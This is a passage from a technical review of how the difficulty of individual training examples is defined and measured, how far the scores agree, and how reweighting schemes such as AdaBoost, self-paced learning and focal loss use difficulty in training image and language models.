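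In the experiments, PVI values for SNLI pairs correlated above 0.80 between different language models. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the correlations were only between 0.40 and 0.65. In each of three datasets, predictions began to go wrong as PVI fell to about 0.5 bits. Some of the CoLA sentences with the lowest PVI were mislabelled. The hardest include "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical.

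The theory assumes the best model in the family, which training may not find. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on SNLI for ten epochs. By the end, usable information was at its lowest, but test accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models were assigning less probability to the right labels, mostly without changing their predictions. Training a model for too long can therefore lower an example's PVI.

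Later papers have adapted pointwise V-usable information. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) estimates it by putting examples in a language model's prompt. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to build tests for datasets, and includes a version of the measure for what an input reveals beyond a simple feature such as its length.

### Why a definition has to name a learner

All four definitions depend on a learner, and they must, because examples differ in difficulty only when learners prefer some prediction rules to others. Smith and colleagues note that if all possible rules counted equally, every example would be equally hard. In a two-class problem, each rule that fits the training data and puts a held-out example in the first class can be paired with a rule that puts it in the second and agrees everywhere else. Half of these rules are therefore right about the example,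 so its hardness is always 0.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that averaging the error over learners would make difficulty independent of any one of them, but the average still depends on how much each learner counts.

The definitions also make different choices about the training data.

| Definition | Learner | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Best complexity (Zhu and colleagues) | One network design, at every setting | Random training sets |
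| Expected error (Zhou and colleagues) | One network design, at fixed settings | Random training sets |
| Instance hardness (Smith and colleagues) | A chosen set of algorithms | The dataset at hand, without the example |
| Pointwise usable information (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | The best model in a family | The whole distribution |

This choice matters for rare examples. Forouzesh and Thiran made ordinary photographs hard just by putting fewer images of the same class in the training set. Expected error and instance hardness would rise for those photographs. Pointwise usable information should stay the same, at least in theory, because Ethayarajh and colleagues say that drawing more training data from the same distribution should not affect it. Their definition therefore does not count a photograph as hard if the only reason is that the dataset is too small.

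Wu's survey found no universally accepted definition of learning difficulty. Wu shares a name with a co-author of both 2022 proposals, so this finding is unlikely to come from a rival. The survey's working description of difficulty is the level of challenge that an example presents to a model in learning or inference.

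## How far the measures agree

The formal definitions conflict, but the commonly used scores might still rank examples similarly. The table groups together scores that rank the four invented examples in the same order.

| Order, easiest first | Scores |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | Loss at epoch 1, mean loss, EL2N at epoch 2, held-out accuracy, memorisation |
| P, R, Q, S | Loss at epoch 5, mean confidence, AUM, EL2N at epoch 5 |
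| P, then Q and R tied, then S | Share of epochs correct, EL2N at epoch 3 |
| P and Q tied, then R, S | First epoch learned |
| P, R, then Q and S tied | Epoch learned for good |
| P, Q, S, R | Variability |
| P, R and S tied, then Q | Forgetting events |

P, the typical example, is always the easiest or tied for easiest. S, the mislabelled example, is the hardest or tied for hardest in 13 of the 15 cases. The measures differ mostly in how they rank Q (borderline) and R (atypical). The orders in the first two rows have a high rank correlation of 0.8, but a median split puts Q in the easy half of one order and R in the easy half of the other, so two of the four examples change halves. Real datasets also combine high correlations with unstable splits.

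### One factor behind most of the scores

In the most thorough comparison, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 forty times for 160 epochs each. They averaged eight scores over the runs: mean loss, mean accuracy, AUM, forgetting events, the epoch at which an image was learned for good, GraNd and EL2N at epoch 20, and the variance of gradients. They added two scores that other researchers had already computed for the same images. One measures how much the outputs of a group of networks differ, and the other measures how much a network's prediction changes when it trains further on data without the image.

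Most pairs of scores had high rank correlations. The lowest, which involved the agreement between networks, was above 0.6. Kwok and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between images, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about 85% of the variation and gave almost equal weight to every score. With ten scores, the share would be the same if every pair had a correlation of 0.83. Forgetting events, the variance of gradients and the two borrowed scores each had a component of their own, and these components together captured about 10% of the variation.

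Kwok and colleagues conclude that the scores share a common notion of difficulty. However, some of the agreement arises because the scores are far from independent. Loss, accuracy and AUM all come from the same predicted probabilities, and Paul and colleagues derived EL2N as an approximation to GraNd. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) show that most methods for finding wrong labels probe a trained model in one of a few ways and can be described with four building blocks.

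The way the measures are constructed can't explain all of their agreement. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which depends on held-out predictions.

Agreement also depends on when in training the scores are taken. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared six scores on CIFAR-10 and found high rank correlations among them. But the training loss of a ResNet-18 after 180 epochs no longer correlated with the other scores, presumably because the network had by then fitted nearly every label, so the remaining differences in loss meant little.

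### Why individual labels are still unreliable

Few practitioners can do forty runs, so Kwok and colleagues checked how much the rankings change between two sets of five runs. The median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%), depending on the score. When they split the images at the median score, 5% to 20% were in the easy half with one set of runs and in the hard half with the other.

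These figures are what high correlations should lead one to expect. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of examples that fall on opposite sides of the two medians is

arccos(ρ)/π,

with the angle in radians.

| Correlation | Share that changes sides |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 30% |

A disagreement of 5% to 20% corresponds to correlations between about 0.99 and 0.8. A correlation is high if most examples keep roughly the same rank. Examples near the threshold change sides after a small move in the ranking, while examples far from it can move a long way without changing sides.

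The median is an especially bad place for a threshold on CIFAR-10. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) reports that a trained "teacher" network gave the right label a probability of at least 0.95 for about 76% of the training images. The median therefore falls among images with nearly identical scores, and small random differences in training can move an image from one half to the other. Scores are more spread out towards the hard end, but two measures can still disagree about which images belong there. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.9, about 30% of the hardest tenth by one score lie outside the hardest tenth by the other. A list of suspected labelling errors drawn from the hardest examples can therefore change a great deal depending on which score is used, even when the scores agree well on the dataset as a whole.

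### Differences between networks

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but scores still differ between network designs. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet and VGG networks of several widths and depths, 20 times each, and tested for every image whether its average score differed between two designs. For many images, the difference was significant. The differences were clearer between ResNet and VGG than between a shallow and a deep ResNet, and the number of parameters explained little of them.

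They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish ResNet-20 from VGG-16 using only the difficulty scores of the eight most sensitive images. For most types of score, it correctly identified every run in a further set. Eight random images did worse, and the eight least sensitive ones did no better than chance. Some differences between networks are therefore systematic, but this test doesn't measure how large they are for an average image, because the team picked these eight from the whole dataset for their sensitivity. The sensitive images also looked harder to the eye than the insensitive ones, so the images a practitioner is most likely to single out as hard are also the ones whose scores depend most on the network.

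Agreement is weaker when networks start from pretrained weights. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer DeiT-Small on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. They scored each image by how quickly the network seemed to forget it after first getting it right. The curve they fitted described the data badly, so the score mostly separates images the network forgot at least once from those it never forgot.

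| Comparison | Retinal scans | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Two runs of DeiT-Small | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| One run of each | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The transformer trained for fewer epochs, but the gap between the last row and the others remained when Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same length. On the bird photographs, the two networks also used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the gap there. The networks agreed most on the extreme cases. When each network's images were ranked by how often they were forgotten, the top tenths shared about 45% of their images for the scans and 25% for the birds, compared with 10% expected by chance.

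These correlations are much lower than those from CIFAR-10, partly because they compare single runs. In an earlier version of the analysis, Daga and Ramu got even lower correlations, between 0.002 and 0.137, because their code mistakenly matched images by their position in the training list, which differed between runs. They had taken this as evidence that forgetting is not reproducible. To catch such errors, they recommend correlating a run with itself through the same code, which should give exactly 1.

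Language models can rank texts similarly by difficulty and still memorise different ones. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same data. The same texts tended to be easy for all the models, with correlations of about 0.95. But models from different families memorised none of the same texts, although models within a family did share some. Texts memorised by one model tended to have high perplexity for the others.

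### Planted wrong labels, outliers and rare images

Correlations show whether scores agree, but not whether they find the examples a practitioner wants. Seedat and colleagues tested whether they do by planting hard examples in clean datasets. They distinguish three broad kinds of hardness: wrong labels, outliers and atypical examples. Wrong labels change the probability of the label given the input but not the distribution of the inputs, while outliers and atypical examples differ from ordinary ones in their inputs.

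Seedat and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that most scores had been tested on only one kind of hardness, usually wrong labels spread evenly over the classes, and often only by looking at a few flagged images. Their benchmark covers 13 methods and eight subtypes of hardness, in more than 14,000 combinations of method, subtype, share of planted examples, dataset, network and random seed. The main tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a score does across all thresholds, so that they did not have to choose one.

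| Kind | How they planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, at random | Every other class equally likely | Among the easiest to detect |
| Wrong label, depending on the image | A car labelled "truck", or a 1 labelled "7" | Harder, but distance from the class average worked very well |
| Distant outlier | Photographs among handwritten digits, or the reverse | Among the easiest to detect |
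| Near outlier | Added noise or a changed texture | Suited to distance scores and to scores based on changes in prediction |
| Atypical | Image enlarged, or shifted so that part is cut off | Among the hardest to detect |

Scores that average a network's confidence or margin over training, such as AUM and the confidence score from dataset cartography, were the best general-purpose measures. GraNd did well when there were few hard examples but fell behind simpler scores as the share of hard examples grew. All the methods became much less accurate as the share of planted hard examples approached one half, and Seedat and colleagues advise using them only when hard examples are a small minority.

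Differences between scores of the same type were rarely statistically significant. Dataset cartography and a later method called Data-IQ could hardly have differed, because both rank hard examples by mean confidence and the benchmark's code computes them under a single entry.

Scores based on confidence, margin, loss or distance from the class average also gave the most consistent rankings between runs. Replacing LeNet with ResNet-18 changed the rankings only a little more than starting a new run did. Both are convolutional networks, so this fits the earlier evidence that similar images are hard for networks with similar designs.

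The results for atypical images are the least convincing. The team enlarged or shifted between 5% and 25% of the images, and at the upper end such images are hardly rare. A network can learn them as another common pattern, which it can't do with the single ostrich or the oddly written seven in Feldman's argument. The training setup may also have put some scores at a disadvantage. The networks trained for only 10 or 20 epochs, which leaves little time for forgetting events, and they used Adam, the optimiser that evened out learning times in Maini and colleagues' tests.

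### How a common factor can hide a failure

A set of scores can agree on almost everything in an ordinary dataset and still fail on one kind of hard example, because that kind may be too small to affect the correlation. Suppose that two scores rank all the correctly labelled examples identically, but one ranks the mislabelled ones as the hardest and the other ranks them as the easiest. If a share ε of the examples is mislabelled and the dataset is large, the rank correlation between the scores is

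1 − 6ε(1 − ε).

Seedat and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 0.5% of CIFAR-10 is mislabelled. With ε = 0.005, the correlation is 0.97, even though the second score is as bad as possible at finding wrong labels. With ε = 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.46. Testing on a benchmark with planted errors therefore reveals a failure that would go unnoticed when comparing scores on clean data, and a high correlation with an established score is weak evidence that a new score can find labelling errors.

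Wrong labels, outliers and rare images can all raise the common factor, so several scores may rate the same example as hard without indicating why. Seedat and colleagues warn that none of these methods can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. Someone who already knows the kind, for instance because the labels came from a web search, can choose a suitable score. When the team added both noisy images and wrong labels, the methods that detected each kind well on its own also detected the mixture well, but they did not separate the two.

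### Length, rare words and annotator disagreement

All these comparisons involve scores that come from a model. People who work with text often use simpler substitutes, such as sentence length, assuming that what is hard for a reader is hard for a model. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) tested this assumption on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. They sort difficulty measures by whether each comes from people or from a model, and by whether it depends on the task.

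| | Independent of the task | Dependent on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Length, word rarity, sentence structure, readability, the age at which people learn the words | Disagreement between annotators |
| Model | Perplexity before fine-tuning | Confidence, variability, share of checks correct, loss |

The survey *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) similarly groups the measures used in language processing by whether they need information about the task and whether they need a model.

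Toborek and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on SNLI ten times each, and recorded their predictions for 3,647 sentence pairs at twelve points in training. Task-independent measures, such as length and word rarity, had almost no correlation with model difficulty or annotator disagreement. Linear and tree-based models that combined all the task-independent measures explained less than 10% of the variance in every measure of model difficulty and less than 5% of the variance in annotator disagreement. The distributions of length, word rarity and perplexity were nearly identical for the pairs that models found easy and the pairs on which their confidence varied most.

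The text measures also mostly correlated weakly with one another. Sentence length correlated at 0.71 with the depth of grammatical structure, but most other correlations were below 0.5 and many were below 0.2. So there is no single "linguistic difficulty" that better measurement might connect to model difficulty.

Annotator disagreement did align with model difficulty. Models tended to have lower confidence, higher loss and fewer correct predictions on pairs that people disagreed about. Disagreement was measured as the entropy of four annotators' labels, which can take only four values because four votes among three labels can split only as 4–0, 3–1, 2–2 or 2–1–1. This coarseness may lower all the measure's correlations, but it can't explain why the text measures failed, since disagreement still correlated with model difficulty.

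This is probably because SNLI asks how two sentences relate. A short, plain pair such as the excavator and the child can have a wrong label, and a long pair can be an obvious contradiction. Most SNLI sentences are also short descriptions of everyday scenes. Length and vocabulary vary more in, say, legal documents, and might matter more there. However, Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings do little to predict which problems language models fail, which suggests that the result is not peculiar to SNLI. Similarly, *A Study on the Predictability of Sample Learning Consistency* (2022) tried to predict an image's consistency score from its features alone and found that they could not fully explain it.

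### Averaging several scores

If each score has its own faults, an average of several might be better than any one of them. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) uses such an average in a study of prostate tissue. The researchers trained networks to find tumours in infrared images and in ordinary images of the same tissue stained with dye. To pick out the hardest training images, they computed seven scores: mean accuracy over training, forgetting events, AUM, EL2N, prediction depth, the variance of gradients, and distance from the nearest class average. They reversed scores where needed so that higher always meant harder, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and took the mean.

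They averaged the scores because each captures a different side of difficulty, and because any one score might be tied to a particular subgroup, so that removing the "hardest" images would really remove that subgroup. When they removed the hardest 5% of the infrared images by the combined score, test accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, but it stayed about the same with the stained images.

The invented examples show what such an average does. Four of the seven scores are available for them.

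| Example | Epochs correct | Forgetting events | AUM | Mean EL2N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Q (borderline) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| R (atypical) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| S (mislabelled) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The average breaks the tie between Q and R in the first column and limits the error from the forgetting count, which on its own ranks S level with P. But including a score that fails on one kind of example makes the average worse at finding that kind. Without the forgetting count, S would score 1.00 and Q 0.56. Including it shrinks the gap between them from 0.44 to 0.08.

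Equal weights also count nearly the same measurement three times, because three of the four columns almost repeat one another. Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 is a problem too, because it depends on the two most extreme examples. If one image had an enormous gradient variance, all the others would be close to 0 on that score, and it would hardly affect their averages.

Averaging different scores does little to stabilize the ranking. Kwok and colleagues used their first principal component, which is close to an equal average of ten scores, as a score. Its rankings and splits varied between sets of runs about as much as those of a typical single score. This is probably because scores from the same run are affected by the same chance events. If a network happens to learn an image late, its mean loss, AUM and forgetting record all make the image look harder. Kwok and colleagues' own results suggest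 this, since closely related scores, such as loss and accuracy, or GraNd and EL2N, rose and fell together from one run to the next. They instead attribute the instability to the leftover variation being independent between scores, but averaging would reduce independent errors. Errors shared within a run can be reduced by averaging over more runs.

Averaging several difficulty scores cannot separate two kinds of hard example if none of the scores separates them. Oh and colleagues count it as a strength that their combined score covers mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical images alike, which suits their aim of finding images that a network had probably memorised. Someone who wants to delete the mislabelled images and keep the atypical ones would do better with two separate scores that respond differently to the two kinds, such as the learning time and second-split forgetting time that Maini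 and colleagues combine.

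## What the split means for reweighting

Most schemes for reweighting examples measure difficulty by the loss or by the probability the model gives to the label, but they differ in whether they give hard examples more weight or less. AdaBoost, self-paced learning and focal loss are well-known schemes that differ in this way.

### Opposite weights from the same signal

AdaBoost trains a series of simple classifiers. After each one, it raises the weight w of every example that the classifier got wrong:

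w ← w · e^α, where α = log[(1 − ε)/ε].

Here ε is the misclassified examples' share of the total weight. If ε is 0.2, their weights quadruple, so they have more influence on how the next classifier is trained.

Self-paced learning leaves hard examples out at first. It chooses weights between 0 and 1 that minimise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ wᵢ = Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ).

The best weight is 1 for an example whose loss is below a threshold λ and 0 for one whose loss is above it. The threshold rises during training, which gradually adds the harder examples.

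Focal loss replaces −log p with

−(1 − p)^γ log p,

so each example has a weight of (1 − p)^γ, which is close to zero when the model is confident of the right label. Its designers meant it for finding objects in photographs, a task in which easy examples greatly outnumber hard ones.

The table applies all three to the invented examples at epoch 2. For AdaBoost, it assumes a classifier that makes the same predictions as the network and has an ε of 0.2 over the whole dataset.

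| Example | Loss | AdaBoost multiplier | Self-paced weight (λ = 0.9) | Focal weight (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical) | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Q (borderline) | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| R (atypical) | 1.05 | 4 | 0 | 0.42 |
| S (mislabelled) | 2.30 | 4 | 0 | 0.81 |

Every weight in the table can be computed from p, since with two classes a prediction is wrong when p is below 0.5. Self-paced learning keeps only P and Q, so it drops the atypical R as well as the mislabelled S. Focal loss gives its largest weight to S, whose share of the total loss rises from 54% to 73%. Neither result is satisfactory. A loss threshold between 1.05 and 2.30 would separate R from S here, but in real datasets the losses of rare and mislabelled examples overlap.

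Focal loss can favour either hard or easy examples, depending on the parameter γ. Zhou and Wu point out that a negative γ makes it favour easy ones.

### The ideal weight and its unknown target

Zhou and Wu explain the disagreement by differences between datasets. They treat reweighting as a way to correct the mix of difficulties in the training data. Let p_train(d) be the density of examples with difficulty d in the training set, and p_target(d) the density that would be best for learning. The weights that make the training mix match the target are

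w(d) = p_target(d) / p_train(d).

Whether the weight rises or falls with difficulty depends on which examples the training set has too many of. "First" in the names below means a larger weight, not an earlier place in training.

| Too many examples that are | Ideal weight as difficulty rises | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Falls | Easy-first |
| Easy | Rises | Hard-first |
| Medium | Falls, then rises | Two-ends-first |
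| Easy or hard, with too few in between | Rises, then falls | Medium-first |

Suppose 80% of a dataset is easy and 20% is hard, and the goal is to give each group half of the total weight. Each easy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If half of the hard examples are mislabelled, those mislabelled examples make up 10% of the data but receive 25% of the weight.

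With the same dataset and difficulty scores, a different target reverses which group gets more weight. If the aim is to match the correctly labelled data, of which eight-ninths is easy, the weights are 1.11 for easy examples and 0.56 for hard ones. The mislabelled examples' share of the total weight then falls to 5.6%.

Zhou and Wu accept that the target is almost impossible to work out for a given task. This leaves the original question open, because any set of weights is ideal for some target. Multiplying the training density by the weights and rescaling gives a target that justifies them. The formula is useful when there is an independent reason to prefer a target. For example, someone who wants equal accuracy on every class can use class size as the measure of difficulty and an even mix of classes as the target, which gives the common rule of weighting each class by the inverse of its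 size. Zhou and Wu also argue that favouring hard examples leads to a more complex model, but that argument depends on the same assumptions as the complexity-based definition of difficulty.

Their practical proposal is to try all four modes and keep the one that does best on validation data. They use a single adjustable function,

w = (d + a)^γ e^(−γ(d + a)), with d = 1 − p,

which can produce any of the modes with suitable values of a and γ. The validation data then stands in for the unknown target, so its labels need to be reliable and its mix of examples has to resemble the one that matters in use.

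The table shows some of their test accuracies on CIFAR-10. In the long-tailed version, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The noisy and long-tailed experiments used different networks.

| Weights | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | Long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Easy-first | 89.3% | 84.6% | 70.5% |
| Medium-first | 89.2% | 85.8% | not given |
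| Hard-first | 82.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Two-ends-first | 80.1% | 75.1% | not given |
| Focal loss | 86.5% | 80.5% | 70.4% |

Favouring easy or medium examples worked best when some labels were wrong, and favouring hard ones worked best when class sizes were unequal, as the theory predicts. Other results in the table are harder to explain. With wrong labels, even weights that favoured hard examples beat no weights by about five points, so the unweighted network may have been poorly tuned. Focal loss, which also favours hard examples, did well on noisy labels but made no difference on the long-tailed data, where it should have helped most. The results therefore depend on the exact weighting formula as well as on whether it favours easy or hard examples.

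### Whether weights matter in large networks

A small model can't fit every example, so the weights determine where it makes its errors. A large network can often fit its whole training set, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some examples to fit others. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still have an effect in that case. They trained networks for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256.

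Early in training, the example weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. For an average test image, 82% of 17 differently weighted models predicted the same class, compared with 78% of models trained with the same example weights from different random starts. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the chance variation. The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

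After a network has classified every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the parameters, which makes all the predictions more confident. Suppose two correctly classified examples are at distances 1 and 2 from a linear boundary, and let k be the size of the parameters. With the exponential loss, their losses are e^(−k) and e^(−2k). If the farther example has a weight of 256, its weighted loss is 94 times that of the nearer one at k = 1, but only 0.012 times at k = 10. As k grows, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss whatever their weights, and gradient descent approaches the boundary that a support vector machine would find.

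*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains more simply why the weights don't affect this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it, and copies don't change any of the margins that determine the boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved how fast the effect fades for linear classifiers on separable data. After t steps of gradient descent, the distance between the classifier's direction and the support vector machine's is at most proportional to

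(log n + D + M) / (γ log t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, and every weight lies between 1/M and M before rescaling. D measures how far the weights differ from the importance of each example in the support vector machine's solution. Weights can therefore change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Larger weights on examples near the boundary make D smaller and can speed training up. Convergence is very slow, however, since halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. In practice, training may well stop while the weights still affect the model.

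These results imply that giving a suspected labelling error a small positive weight only delays the moment when a network fits the wrong label. With enough training, the network fits it anyway. A weight of zero removes the example, which can move the final boundary. Self-paced learning gives some examples zero weight, but only until λ rises enough to include them again. The weights in focal loss shrink towards zero as p approaches 1, a case the theorem does not cover, but focal loss still falls exponentially as the margin grows, so it should lead to the same boundary.

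### When weights keep their effect

Stopping training early is the simplest way to preserve the effect of weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the large classes apart by step 40, but the small ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

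The explanation for the delay comes from a simplified two-layer model trained on squared error. If the large classes are R times the size of the small ones, the model takes about √R times as long to distinguish the small classes from each other. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size remove the delay exactly. Weighted and unweighted training still end with the same outputs. The analysis covers only difficulty due to small classes, so it doesn't show that weights based on each example's loss have the same benefit.

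Regularisation can also preserve the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of it. This fits the theory, in which the effect disappears only as the parameters grow. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, though the reason is less clear. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody knows how to choose the penalty that gives the intended effect.

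Wang and colleagues blame the loss function, not the size of the network. They replace the usual loss, which declines exponentially, with one that declines more slowly, such as 1/margin. In the example with distances of 1 and 2, the losses become 1/k and 1/(2k), so a weight of 256 on the farther example makes its loss 128 times the nearer one's, however large k grows. In tests on imbalanced sets of photographs, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in accuracy. The best weight can be much larger than the imbalance, though. In one of their theoretical settings, it is about 1,000 for a class ten times smaller than the other.

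Weights also keep their effect when someone retrains only the last layer of a large network, because that layer alone often can't fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight on the smaller of two classes that equalises their error rates, for squared loss and normally distributed data:

ρ = r + (r − 1) δ/(2π − δ).

Here r is the ratio of the class sizes, π is the smaller class's share of the data, and δ is the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of training examples. If π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, then r = 4 and the best weight is 7, well above the usual choice of 4. If δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors. In tests on photographs, the best weight also increased as the amount of data decreased.

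Finally, weights have a lasting effect when no model of the chosen kind can fit every label. Xu and colleagues proved that in this case the weights change the boundary a linear classifier converges to. This can do harm when inputs are ambiguous. For example, certain inputs might have label 1 in 75% of cases and label 0 in the rest, with the label 0 cases counted as hard. With the earlier weights of 0.625 for easy examples and 2.5 for hard ones, the probability of label 1 that minimizes the weighted loss falls from 0.75 to 0.43, so the model predicts the less likely label.

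### Resampling hard classes

An alternative to reweighting is to change how many examples of each difficulty the dataset contains. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size but some are much harder than others. A ResNet-18 recognised 95% of the images of motorcycles in CIFAR-100 but only 51% of the images of boys.

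An early version of the study compared AUM, EL2N and forgetting counts, and chose AUM because it was the most consistent between random starts. The study averaged AUM within each class, removed the easiest images from easy classes, and added images to hard ones. Three of the four ways of adding images duplicated existing ones, and the fourth blended them. None of the four gave a meaningful improvement, and making the class sizes more or less unequal had no significant effect.

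Pukowski and Osmani suspected that the added images contained too little new information. The theory of weighting supports this, since copying an image is equivalent to raising its weight, and a network that fits all its training data mostly ignores weights. They also say that AUM may have been the wrong score. A consistent score isn't necessarily correct, and there is no true measure of difficulty to check it against.

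A later version supports the researchers' first explanation. They added new images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and used AUM to pick the hardest. The gap between easy and hard classes in the share of images recognised fell from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The improvement was nearly twice as large with the hardest generated images as with randomly chosen ones. However, the networks also mistook more images of other things for members of the hard classes.

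### Weighting text in pretraining

Language models are less likely to reach the point where example weights stop mattering. The same words can continue in many ways, so no model can predict every token in its pretraining text with certainty. But researchers don't agree on which texts to favour for language models either.

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) tested several weighting rules on models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*. The rules that gave less weight to redundant text, on which the model's loss was already low, tended to work best. By contrast, *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives more weight to low-loss data, but it weights whole domains, such as mathematics or general knowledge. Each domain's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its loss, so a domain with a quarter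 of another's loss gets twice the weight. In a test on 30 billion tokens, this rule did about as well as a good fixed ratio of weights, without the trial runs needed to find that ratio.

Both approaches can be right, because a difference in loss between two domains may mean only that one kind of text is more predictable. *DomainPilot* (2026) argues that the loss on a text mixes novelty, noise, the difficulty of the domain and the instability of losses on short texts. A rule based on loss alone treats a given loss the same way, whichever of these produced it.

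The best direction may also change during training. Zhou and Wu expect easy-first weights to suit the early stages, when most examples have a high loss, and hard-first weights to suit later ones. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) uses the reverse order. It first favours texts with high self-influence because they drive learning. Later it gives them less weight, because a high score from a well-trained model often indicates noise.

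Another option is to choose hard texts more often when assembling batches, which has the same average effect as giving them more weight. Computing the loss of every candidate takes a lot of compute, so *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (Rasal, 2026) predicts it from four simple features, including text length and the share of rare words. The third of texts with the highest predicted loss supplies 57% of the training examples, the middle third 29% and the lowest third 14%. For a 130-million-parameter model, validation loss was 5% higher than with random batches after 2,000 steps, but 6% to 13% lower at the later checkpoints.

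These gains are weak evidence for choosing hard texts. The reported validation losses are between 0.005 and 0.015, which would mean the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 99%. That is far too high for unseen natural text and suggests that the evaluation had an error or that the validation data overlapped with the training data. The gains also don't depend on how well the method picks out hard texts. At step 6,000, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was only 0.001, yet the reported improvement was 11%.

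### Weighting in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a new reason to favour easy examples, because doing so can help a model keep abilities it gained in pretraining. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) give more weight to examples on which the pretrained model has a low loss, so that fine-tuning changes the model less. When they trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems this way, accuracy on GSM8K was 0.8% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model kept 5.4% more of its accuracy on other tasks.

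They can also help with the new task itself, if the model is already good at it. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the usual loss for each token, −log p, with the loss 1 − p. The gradient of 1 − p equals the gradient of −log p multiplied by p, so the new loss weights each token's usual gradient by p. A token with probability 0.1 has a tenth of its usual influence. They also tried the usual loss while ignoring tokens with probability below 0.2, which is the self-paced rule with a fixed loss threshold of 1.61. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

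| Model | −log p | 1 − p | −log p, without tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1% | 19.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7% | 36.5% | 38.2% |

Reducing the influence of hard tokens helped every model, but the advantage did not carry over to less familiar subjects. On medical questions, the reweighted loss and the usual loss gave nearly the same results. The usual loss did better on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, which the models had probably never seen.

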